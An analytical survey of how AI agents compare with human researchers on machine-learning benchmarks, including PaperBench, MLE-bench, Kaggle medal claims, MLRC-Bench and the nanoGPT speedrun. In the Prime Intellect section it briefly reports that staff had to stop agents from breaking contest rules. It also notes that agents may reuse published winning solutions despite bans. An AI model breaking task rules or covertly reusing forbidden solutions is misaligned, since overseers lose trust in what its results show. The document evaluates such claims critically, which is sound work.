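No later comparison appears to use the same papers, full rubric, grader and hours as the human trial. Chen and colleagues come closest. They ran all 20 papers with the execution step, using GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and their own system, AiScientist, in which several specialised agents share their plans and results through files. Their per-paper scores allow the average to be recomputed for the three papers the humans attempted.

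| Who or what | Items graded | Grader | Time | Average on the three papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three human attempts | All | o3-mini | 48 hours | 41.4% |
| o1 | All | o3-mini | 36 hours | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | All | GPT-5.4 | 24-hour limit | 33.1% |
| AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash | All | GPT-5.4 | 24-hour limit | 33.9% |
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | All | GPT-5.4 | 24-hour limit | 31.1% |
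| Best of three human attempts | Code only | o3-mini | 48 hours | 72.4% |
| DeepCode | Code only | o3-mini | Not stated | 75.9% or 76.7% |

All three newer results are below the human figure, but the agents had half the time and a different grader. A stricter or more lenient grader could change the scores by several points, and nobody has regraded the human submissions with GPT-5.4.

Selecting the best AI scores could also close most of the gap. Chen and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Taking the highest score on each paper from any of the seven gives an average of 40.2%, compared with 41.4% for the humans. This comparison is no fairer than the original, because it takes the best of seven scores across different systems, but it shows how much the humans' eight-point lead depends on which side is scored on its best attempt.

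We don't yet know whether current agents beat the doctoral students on the full test. GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model, and 24 hours may have been too short for it. Settling the question would take nine 48-hour runs of a current agent, three on each of the three papers, scored by the original grader. Grading all nine would cost about $600 at OpenAI's 2025 estimate.

Other published PaperBench scores are even harder to compare with the human trial, because evaluators have changed the test in several ways:

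- OpenAI used a ten-paper subset for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of the code-only version and stopped its baseline agents after an hour.
- *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used the code-only version with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In OpenAI's own check, that model had an F1 score of 0.59, not far above random guessing.

### Replication tests without human participants

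More recent benchmarks test newer models but don't compare them with people. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 replication tasks from several scientific disciplines. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 59% partial credit, but it fully reproduced only 14% of the papers. As with the doctoral students, a respectable partial-credit score can hide how rarely an attempt fully reproduces the published result.

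*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives no partial credit in its headline figure. It tests agents on one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major ML conference, and counts a success only if the agent reproduces that result within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best agent succeeded on 15% of the papers whose authors had released no code, the setting closest to PaperBench.

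Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort by Raff, published in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. The papers Raff tried to reproduce were older, and the human and agent efforts did not share a task set, a time limit or a grader, so the results don't show that people are four times better than agents.

The 15% also understates what agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, none of them among the strongest available, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. Many of these agents gave up early, as o1 did on PaperBench before OpenAI changed its scaffold.

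### Reproducing known speedups

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by timing their code, so it needs no rubric or model grader. Its 19 tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. An agent starts with the code behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It may also get hints about what the next record-holder changed, given as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a prose description or a short paper.

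The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers, so matching the old record scores 0 and matching the new one scores 1. If people cut the training time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it scores 0.5. Zhao and colleagues reran the human code on the agents' hardware, eight H100 GPUs. An agent could test up to 20 versions of the code, with at most an hour for each.

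The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered an average of 46% of the speedup with all the hints. With pseudocode alone it recovered about 40%, whether it refined its earlier versions or made 20 separate attempts. Without hints, when agents had to discover an improvement themselves rather than replicate one, none recovered more than 20%.

Errors also built up when the agent had to continue from its own code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the next and none of the third. This setup is a more realistic test of research, because each result in research depends on earlier ones, but it was run only with o3-mini.

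Contamination would have raised these scores, so it doesn't explain why they are low. Missing knowledge may explain some failures, since one record relied on a software feature that was probably too new to be in two of the models' training data. But giving o3-mini the documentation lowered its share on that record from 10% to 6%.

The average counts every record equally, whether it saved minutes or seconds. Agents tended to do worse on later records, so an average weighted by time saved could be quite different.

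The benchmark's human baseline is the record. Nobody gave ML researchers the same hints and 20 attempts, and some of them might also have missed part of the speedup. But the record-holders had to find the improvements themselves, while the agents were told what to build.

The claim that agents struggle to reproduce known improvements holds for the four models tested (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and these four are now far behind the best models. It is not known whether even these four did worse than researchers working from the same hints.

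## Kaggle and research-competition leaderboards

Apart from Anthropic's hiring test, the trials described so far had only a few people on each task. A finished competition provides hundreds or thousands of human results, already scored, but the evaluator had no control over who those people were, how long they worked or what tools they had.

### How Kaggle competitions become a benchmark

In Kaggle competitions, teams build models that make predictions from a dataset, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Teams get training data with the answers and test data without them. They upload predictions, often up to five times a day, and see their score on one part of the test data (the public leaderboard). The final ranking uses another part (the private leaderboard), because teams could otherwise improve their rank by tuning their models to the public scores.

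OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The researchers started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those run by Kaggle's community, which are less rigorously vetted, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They estimated that an experienced engineer today would need under two hours to write a sensible solution for 22 of the 75, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time to train models. Prizes averaged about $26,000 per competition.

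An agent gets the description and the data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU to produce a file of predictions. It can check that the file has the right format, but it doesn't see a score. OpenAI's code scores the file and looks up where it would have ranked on the private leaderboard. The main result is the percentage of attempts that would have earned a medal.

### What a medal is worth

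In competitions with at least 1,000 teams, Kaggle gives at least a bronze medal to the top 10% and at least a silver to the top 5%. Gold goes to the top ten plus one more team for every 500 entered. With 2,000 teams, this gives:

- Gold: 10 + 2,000/500 = 14 teams, ranked 1 to 14.
- Silver: 5% of 2,000 is 100, so the 86 teams ranked 15 to 100.
- Bronze: 10% of 2,000 is 200, so the 100 teams ranked 101 to 200.

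The lowest bronze therefore beats 1,800 teams. Medals are easier to win in smaller competitions. With fewer than 250 teams, everyone in the top 40% gets one. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), one MLE-bench competition, on detecting insults, had only 50 teams, so 20th place would earn bronze. MLE-bench also applies these medal cutoffs to competitions that never awarded medals.

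Kaggle is open to almost anyone, and entrants include professionals and students following a course. Some of those 1,800 teams may have worked for months, while others probably uploaded one quick attempt. If 2,000 ML researchers had all worked on the problem full time, the score needed for the top 10% would be much higher. A bronze medal shows that an agent beat most entrants, but nobody measured how much effort they made. Gold is a more meaningful standard because the top 14 teams out of 2,000 very likely tried hard.

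Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in more than 75 competitions, and regard a perfect score on their benchmark as comparable to what the best Kagglers achieve over years. But those nine chose which competitions to enter, and the count leaves out competitions where they won nothing, so there is no human medal rate to compare with an agent's.

### Which differences favour which side

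Human competitors have the advantage of more time, often weeks or months, while the standard agent run lasts a day. In 2024, giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Time limits can also stop a stronger agent from finishing good work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, describe how an agent called Pro² worked out that it needed high-resolution images for a breast cancer competition and tried a larger network. Training became unstable, and the agent's attempt to fix this ran past a four-hour limit on each experiment, while a human team could have let it run over the weekend.

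The public leaderboard also helped human competitors by letting them see whether an idea worked on data outside their training set. MLE-bench agents have to judge this from training data alone.

The test data differ too. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so OpenAI usually built a new test set by holding back part of the public training data, typically 10%. This leaves agents less training data than the humans had, which slightly favours the humans. The new test set can also be easier or harder than the original, and scores depend more on luck when it is small, as in a competition on kidney images where it contains only three images. OpenAI checked that sample submissions and gold-level submissions scored about as they should, and expects the scores to be comparable on average.

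Newer technology favours the agents, probably by a lot. An agent working on a ten-year-old competition can download a pretrained network that didn't exist when the original entrants competed. Chen, Peng and colleagues give some idea of how much looking up methods helps. On the 22 easiest competitions, a plain coding agent won a medal with its first complete solution 12% of the time. A version with the same models and tools that first searched for relevant methods did so 29% of the time. The human entrants could search too, but only through what existed then.

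Published solutions also favour the agents, because winners often explain their methods on Kaggle and a model may have been trained on those posts. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing other people's solutions and compares their code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition. OpenAI found no plagiarism among the 2024 medals. It also rewrote the competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely moved (8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions). Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues concede that these checks can't catch an agent that reuses a winner's general strategy, and that the results may not hold for later models.

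Web access has made this harder to control. Pro² searches the web and academic literature before it starts, and a search about an old Kaggle problem can easily turn up the winner's account. On the five hardest tasks studied, Pro² used more of the winners' known techniques than a version without its list of suspected problems. It may have diagnosed the problems well or found the answers, and a medal count can't show which.

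### Repeated runs and uneven averages

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted. Published medal rates are usually averages over separate runs, so they don't include the gain from extra attempts.

The boost from allowing several runs may be much smaller for recent agents. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent won a medal in at least one of three runs on 72.0% of competitions, compared with an average of 70.2% for a single run. It mostly succeeded on the same competitions each time.

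Average medal rates also depend on how many easy competitions a benchmark includes. Pro² won medals in 89.4% of the 22 easiest competitions, averaged over three runs, and in 70.7% of all 75 in a single run. If it did equally well on the easiest 22 in that single run, it won medals in about 63% of the other 53.

Scores on subsets of a benchmark need care. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, based on six medals in seven competitions, all chosen from the 22 easiest and run once each. The rate appears higher than any result on the full benchmark, but one more failure would have lowered it to 71%.

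The choice of competitions also explains an early disagreement about how agents compare with Kaggle entrants. Weco AI claimed in 2024 that AIDE, its scaffold for Kaggle problems, beat more than half of human competitors. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions, and concluded that their competitions were harder than Weco's. Weco's claim holds if limited to the competitions it picked.

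### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

When MLE-bench came out, the best performer was o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE but in only 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose research scaffold. MLAB often stopped within minutes or filled the model's memory by opening enormous files.

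By late 2026, several systems had passed 70%. The highest published score on the full benchmark is Pro²'s 76.0%. Most earlier agents repeatedly edit a program and keep whatever scores better. Pro² keeps a list of what might be limiting its score, with possible remedies and a confidence level for each. It tests one remedy at a time, updates the list, and only then tunes the details.

Entrants in one competition had to identify the chemical formula shown in each of millions of drawings of molecules. Pro² first cropped out the white borders and raised the resolution, on the hypothesis that shrinking the images erased fine detail. Its average error fell from more than 15 wrong characters per molecule to 4.6. It then restricted its output to chemically possible molecules, which lowered the error to 1.7, enough for a bronze medal.

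The table shows Pro² beside the 2024 result and four other systems. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that penalises slow experiments when choosing what to try next. The system in *MLEvolve* (2026) had half the standard time. AIBuildAI-2 held the previous record.

| System | Main model | Time and GPU | Above median | Any medal | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 hours, A10 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 9.4% |
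| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours, A100 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 31.1% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 hours, H200 | 76.0% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 hours, up to two GPUs | Not reported | 70.2% | Not reported |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours, A100 | Not reported | 70.7% | Not reported |
| Pro² | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 hours, A100 | 84.0% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
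| Pro² | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 hours, A100 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 25.3% |

The rows differ in hours, hardware and models, so they are not a controlled comparison. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another agent, omits the public leaderboard's scores from its results table for a similar reason. Each of the two Pro² figures also comes from a single run. In 2024, o1-preview's average over 16 runs had a standard error of 1.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between single runs. If Pro² varies that much, the 5.3-point difference between its 24-hour and 48-hour runs could be due to chance.

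The rise since 2024 is far too large to be luck. Agents in late 2026 could probably do even better, since Pro² relies mainly on a small, fast model.

The claim that agents reach medal level in about three quarters of past Kaggle competitions holds if limited to one 48-hour run with web access and modern tools. This doesn't mean that the agents would have won those medals at the time, or that they could do an ML engineer's job. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues concede that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a fixed measure of success, while real AI research often starts without any of these.

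### Medals and the beat ratio

Some evaluators report the share of entrants that an agent outscores, averaged over all competitions. *MLEvolve* calls this the beat ratio. It can differ greatly from the medal rate.

Suppose every competition is large enough that a medal requires a place in the top 10%. Agent A beats 95% of entrants in half the competitions and 20% in the rest, so its medal rate is 50% and its beat ratio is 57.5%. Agent B beats 88% of entrants every time, so it wins no medals but has a beat ratio of 88%. An employer who wants reliable work would probably prefer B.

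One agent can win gold more often than another but place lower on average. *MLE-World* (2026) compares versions of AIDE on a set of MLE-bench tasks. The basic version won gold with 11.8% of its submissions, and a variant called Fusion won gold with 5.9%. But Fusion produced a valid file more often (96% against 78%), and its average leaderboard position was ten percentage points higher.

Medals can also depend on very small differences in score. In a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams had a perfect score. A score of 0.99996 out of 1 was better than those of 87.7% of entrants but did not earn a medal.

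The beat ratio also has a weakness because it counts abandoned entries as much as serious ones. Outscoring 80% of entrants could mean beating 80% of those who tried hard, or nearly everyone who gave up plus a minority of those who didn't. It is safer to report both measures, along with the gold rate. In the table, Pro² beats the median entrant most often, but MLEvolve wins about a third more golds in a quarter of the time.

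*The FM Agent* (2025) takes its agent's medals as a sign that the agent can exceed most human ML researchers on specific, complex tasks. The agent beat the median entrant in 51.6% of competitions, which supports the narrower claim that it outperformed most Kaggle entrants in about half of the competitions.

The same paper credits the agent with the top result in 33 of the 75 competitions, "surpassing all other participants on the leaderboard". These other participants must be AI systems, because beating every human team would have earned a gold medal, and the agent won gold in 22.7% of the competitions, or about 17.

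### Agent K and the grandmaster claim

Kaggle's highest career title for users is Grandmaster, and the next is Master. In November 2024, researchers at Huawei and University College London announced an agent called Agent K in *Large language models orchestrating structured reasoning achieve Kaggle grandmaster level*. They have since revised and renamed the paper. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024), the revised version, places Agent K slightly above the median Kaggle Master.

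Agent K first works through a fixed series of steps, such as sorting the data and choosing a measure of success, and has to pass an automatic test at each one. It then summarises what worked and uses the summary to write complete solutions freely. It ran on the open model Qwen2.5-72B for two days on competitions with tabular data and four days on most others, with two attempts at each. Unlike MLE-bench agents, it submitted its predictions to Kaggle, so it was scored on the original test data and could use public leaderboard scores as the human teams had.

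The agent's results across 81 competitions would have earned 9 gold, 8 silver and 12 bronze medals. Only eight of these 29 medals (four gold and four silver) came from competitions that gave medals. The rest came from practice and teaching competitions, including a house-price exercise for a machine-learning course. Grosnit and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in such competitions may be less committed.

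Becoming a Grandmaster takes five gold medals, so Agent K would fall short even if all its results in competitions with real medals counted. Counting golds from any competition makes the title look easy to earn. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues point out that o1-preview would also qualify that way, with an average of seven golds on MLE-bench, but they list reasons not to take this literally.

The revised claim is based on a chess-style rating that treats each competition as a set of head-to-head matches. Grosnit and colleagues rated Agent K against the 7,311 Kaggle users who had entered at least three of the same competitions, and it placed in the top 18%. The top 2% of over 200,000 users mentioned in the paper's abstract refers to how rare Masters are, not to where Agent K placed.

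A typical Master is only around the top 18% of this group. One likely reason is that the study used each person's title at the time of writing, while the competitions go back to 2011. Someone who is a Master now may have entered an introductory competition years ago as a beginner, and that result counts towards the Master's rating, which makes the Masters easier to match.

Grosnit and colleagues answer two other objections themselves. The first is that Agent K used technology the human entrants didn't have. After they removed every submission that relied on models released after the competition ended, 19 of the 29 medals remained, so about a third had depended on newer technology. If Pro² lost the same share of its 57 medals on MLE-bench, it would keep about 37, still half of the competitions. This is only an illustration, because the agents and the competitions differ.

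The second objection is that the model may have memorised published solutions. The Agent K paper argues that the agent adapts and combines too many parts for direct copying to be likely, and that it also did well in competitions that ended after its model's training cutoff. The first argument is weak because an agent can reuse a winner's strategy without copying any code. The second is better evidence, but it covers few competitions.

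The claim that Agent K reached Grandmaster level fails. The claim that it performed slightly above the median Master holds if it is limited to Masters' ratings on the competitions they shared with Agent K and specifies that the agent had newer tools.

### Competitions that the model could not have seen

An agent entered in a live competition cannot look up a published winning solution, and its rivals can use the same tools. The medals on MLE-bench and most of Agent K's medals are hypothetical because they come from competitions that had already ended.

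Agent K came closest to live conditions in two contests from Kaggle's Playground series, which ended in May 2024 and June 2025. Both ended after the cut-off for its model's training data, which Grosnit and colleagues give as the end of 2023. Agent K beat more than 88% of entrants in each, which is good evidence that it could handle ordinary tabular data without having seen the answers. However, Playground contests are practice events, and in a contest with over 1,000 teams, beating 88% of entrants falls just short of a bronze medal.

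Live competitions may also be harder for agents because Kaggle's contests now include mathematical puzzles, designing AI agents, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Grosnit and colleagues say that Agent K would need substantial changes to compete effectively in these. This evidence does not settle whether the best agents of 2026 would win medals in a live competition with prize money. A few entries under a declared account, with the agent's hours and number of submissions published, would be better evidence than another percentage point on MLE-bench.

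### MLRC-Bench and the top entrant

Kaggle problems rarely require a new method, so *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions that ML conferences and workshops held between 2022 and 2024. Entrants had to invent a method, for example to make a model forget selected training data or to merge several language models into one.

The human baseline is also much higher. The normalised score runs from the organisers' starting solution to the winning entry, so an agent has to match the best team to get full marks, whereas a Kaggle bronze can go to 200 teams.

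Agents had five hours per attempt, or ten on a rainfall competition where training took longer. They could test ideas on development data but not on the hidden test. Zhang and colleagues made eight attempts with each agent and reported the best. The strongest agent, an experimental version of Google's Gemini from December 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap on average:

| Competition | Share of the gap closed |
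|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1% |
| Recovering hidden backdoor triggers | 12.9% |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6% |
| Merging language models | 5.0% |
| Product recommendation | 0.1% |
| Locating actions in video | -0.5% |
| Learning from few examples | -1.1% |

Without rainfall prediction, the average is 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues think agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. If so, even the 9.3% partly reflects recall. Taking the best score on each competition from any agent they tested gives only about 15%.

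A single competition can also decide which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged -5.2%, the worst result of all, because its machine unlearning method scored -94.7%. On the other six competitions it averaged 9.7%, almost the same as Gemini's 9.9%.

When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from winning entries and leading papers, its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, so a lack of good ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The Gemini agent fixed only 17% of the errors it met when running code. Human ideas did raise the chance that at least one of several attempts would close 5% of the gap.

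The scaffold probably caused some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues used MLAB, with which GPT-4o won about a tenth as many medals on MLE-bench as it did with AIDE. They chose MLAB because AIDE writes single-file programs and these competitions need changes across a larger codebase. The five-hour limit also hurt the agents' results, although reporting the best of eight attempts improved them.

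The score compares the agent with the winner, so it doesn't show how the agent would rank among the other entrants. The median entrant may have closed 80% of the gap or 5%.

The claim that the best tested agent closed 9.3% of the gap to the top entrant is accurate. The broader claim that agents struggle to invent effective methods holds for the five models tested, working in MLAB for a few hours, but is undecided for current agents. Medal rates on MLE-bench have more than quadrupled since 2024, but this is weak evidence about research competitions because much of that success may come from finding and combining published methods.

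## Public records for training small language models

Unlike a Kaggle competition, a speedrun has no end date, so its leaderboard can keep changing. Each record-holder publishes the winning code and the next contributor starts from it, so an agent that enters competes with the accumulated work of all earlier contributors.

### How the nanoGPT speedrun works

The best-known contest of this kind is the nanoGPT speedrun, from which Zhao and colleagues took their replication tasks. Volunteers train a language model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, on a fixed collection of web text. The clock stops when the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text left out of its training, falls to 3.28. Official runs use eight H100 GPUs, but contributors may change the model's design, the training method and the low-level code.

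The NanoGPT speedrun began in May 2024 with a time of about 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By May 2026 it was about 82 seconds.

Gains are now so small that random variation can hide them. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of one attempt on the record, reports that cutting training from 1,440 steps to 1,410 saved 1.64 seconds on the contributors' machine but raised the average loss over ten runs to 3.283, just above the target. The improvement they eventually found saved 0.55 seconds on the same machine. Even the existing record's loss varied between runs by more than its margin below the target, so contributors have to average many runs to show that a gain is real.

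Some ideas from the speedrun have spread to much larger models. The main example is Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data), which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. But a trick that helps the speedrun's small model may not help one a thousand times larger. In addition, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns that the speedrun suffers from benchmark hacking.

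### Four records credited to AI agents

In April 2026, METR published an analysis of the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set by March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, rated how non-obvious each idea was, using the categories shallow (such as upgrading a software library), moderate, deep and breakthrough (such as Muon).

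Ideas rated shallow or moderate produced about a 21-fold speedup, and those rated deep or breakthrough multiplied that by only about 1.5. A low rating therefore doesn't mean a contribution was useless.

The official history credits four of the records jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four agents were specialised systems for ML research and optimisation rather than general coding assistants.

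| Record | Agent | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Training across several GPUs, and the gates on some of the model's connections |
| 60 | Locus | Low-level code for calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | How low-level code reads and writes memory |
| 72 | Station | The lowest learning rate, and a start on shorter texts |

METR rated all four records shallow to moderate and traced each one to existing ideas. It doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, since the four records look much like recent human ones, and nobody has disclosed how much the human partners directed the work, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agents used.

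Chance alone could explain the lack of new ideas. About a third of the records since January 2025 introduced an idea invented in the speedrun. If agents' records introduced new ideas at the same rate, four in a row without one would happen about 20% of the time (two thirds to the fourth power).

The ratings also leave out some useful work. Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

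The claim that AI agents have set speedrun records holds only for agents that worked with a human partner, and how much the human helped is unknown. It is also unclear whether the agents' ideas are shallower than those of human contributors.

### Prime Intellect's 2% lead

In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported a much larger effort, this time with general coding agents. Its report, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, describes two weeks of work by Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5.

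Both agents worked on the speedrun's optimiser track, where contributors can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the model's initial weights. The model, its architecture and its data are fixed. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect announced that both had beaten the human baseline and that Opus held the record with 2930 steps, 2% fewer than the baseline's 2990.

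The human record kept changing during those two weeks. When the agents started, the best public record was 3225 steps, according to the project archive, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*.

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 3100 | 3296, then 3205 after the agents exchanged notes |
| Run that required new ideas | No improvement | No improvement |
| Second run | 3040 | 3037 |
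| Third run | 2930 | 2950 |

Human contributors overtook both agents between the second and third runs, presumably by setting the 2990-step record in the headline. Prime Intellect then restarted the agents to see how much further they could get overnight.

Both agents could read the human contributors' latest submissions, including those the contest had not yet accepted. The winning recipe relies heavily on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had published. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run, and Claude found Contra-Muon only because it stopped working and fetched the new submissions after a restart.

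A critic whose posts appear on Trendshift called the results overblown, saying nearly all the improvements came from copying human records and open submissions. Prime Intellect largely agrees about where the ideas came from. It found the agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving.

The best evidence for this is the run in which every proposal had to pass a novelty check. Neither agent improved on the baseline in that run. That result contradicts the claim in Prime Intellect's own summary that the agents set new records "in every session".

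Calling the rest of the work copying is slightly unfair, though, because speedrun contributors routinely build on each other's code, and no human submission had yet combined these methods as effectively. For the final recipe, Claude also tested which parts it could remove and retuned some settings, which saved about 20 steps.

The agents were less autonomous than the title suggests. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. Mostly they only checked on progress, but sometimes they stopped rule-breaking, moved an agent off a method it was fixated on, or restarted it. Once the agents had beaten the 3500-step reference solution, staff reminded them to keep improving, as their instructions already required. Claude also kept stopping to ask for directions and spent about 22 hours of the first run idle.

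The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on roughly 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect gives no comparable figures for the people behind the 2990-step record, so the result can't show that agents are more efficient than people.

The 2930-step recipe is probably a real improvement, because the contest requires results to pass a statistical test. It is less clear whether the same agents would produce an improvement in another two weeks. In a later experiment, two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours, a gap nearly as large as the agents' 60-step lead.

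The claim that agents beat the human baseline is true only of one track, where they briefly held the record. Two agents combined known methods into recipes that needed 1% to 2% fewer steps than the best human entry at the time. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours and had 100 interventions and access to human contributors' newest work.

### Who has held the record since

By August 2026 people were well ahead again. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the human record as 2,600 steps, 330 fewer than the agents' best in May. The 2,600-step record comes from an open submission that the contest had not yet accepted. AI may also have contributed to it, since speedrun contributors can use AI assistants.

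The same article reports a better-controlled experiment, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and was told only that a better method existed. To count as a record, a recipe had to reach an average loss slightly below 3.28 over eight training runs, with random seeds the agent couldn't change. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one after about a day.

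Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for each model. These are some of them:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Agent | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, in Kimi Code | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

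The gap is measured from the starting solution, at 3,290 steps, to the human record, but the two step counts come from different tests. The contest had accepted the starting solution at 3,250 steps, and the solution needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. If the human record also needed 40 more steps to pass that test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

GPT-5.5's results help show how much the agents in May had gained from other people's work. In May, with human submissions, Claude's notes and two weeks to work, GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps. In August, without internet access, it got down only to 3,234. The August run lasted about a day, which probably explains part of the difference.

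Fable 5 did far better without looking anything up. It beat the May record by 204 steps using about 1,670 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of what the two agents had used in May. Its training data may have included some of the methods, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The strongest models mostly tried the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully. For example, they repeated experiments with borderline results and retested rejected ideas after changing the rest of the recipe.

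The scaffold seems to have mattered less than the model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds for three models on this track and found little effect on the final records relative to the noise. For example, Kimi K3's two results are only 44 steps apart.

Fable 5 still trailed the human record on the optimiser track in August, so the claim that people lead there holds for the models tested then but is undecided for newer ones. Prime Intellect also cites a test less favourable to agents, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents with about 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

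### Two very different "best human experts"

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also takes one of its two human baselines from record holders. Its system has a language model propose ideas, turn them into code and run them on GPUs. The results go back to the model, which combines the ideas that worked and proposes new ones. This continues for ten rounds.

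The system worked on two tasks, and Si and colleagues compared its best result on each with that of the "best human expert".

| | Post-training: accuracy on maths problems | Pre-training: time to reach a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting solution | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| AI system | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| "Best human expert" | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The system appears to beat the best expert on one task but to be more than nine times slower on the other. Most of this difference comes from who the experts were.

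The post-training task was to improve a small model's mathematical reasoning within a fixed training time. The expert baseline was a student's score of 68.8%, the top entry on the leaderboard when Stanford's graduate course on language models, CS336 (2025), set the same task as an assignment. The course handout describes the assignment as hands-on experience. Students had to build several training methods, including GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that served as the starting solution here. The top student was probably very capable, but had coursework to finish and limited reason to keep improving the entry after taking the lead. Si and colleagues don't report how many hours the student spent on it.

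The system tried about 500 ideas with each of three models, and its 69.4% result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best results from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were 61.6% and 60.0%, both more than seven points below the student's.

A lead of 0.6 points could also easily be due to chance. Every accuracy that Si and colleagues report for a single idea is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems, so the system's lead would be three problems. That lead would be the strongest evidence if the system's model solved every problem the student's model solved, plus three more. Even then, two equally good models that differed on only three problems would split them 3–0, one way or the other, a quarter of the time. The two models probably differed on many more problems, which makes a lead that large even more likely to occur by chance.

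The lead is weaker still because the system's score is the highest accuracy that the best of about 500 ideas reached at any point during training, on the same problems that guided the search. The student may also have chosen a best attempt, but probably from fewer than 500.

The claim that the system beat the best human expert at post-training is unsupported, because the human was the top student on a course and the system's lead was too small to be meaningful. With the best of three models, the system did match that student.

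On the pre-training task, the expert baseline was the nanoGPT speedrun's December 2025 record of 2.1 minutes, reached after a year and a half of work by dozens of people. METR later estimated that the 82 records set up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours in total, or about 20 hours each. At that rate, the 57 or so records set by December took about 1,150 hours. The Hiverge agent helped to set one of these, record 32, so the human baseline was partly an AI system's work.

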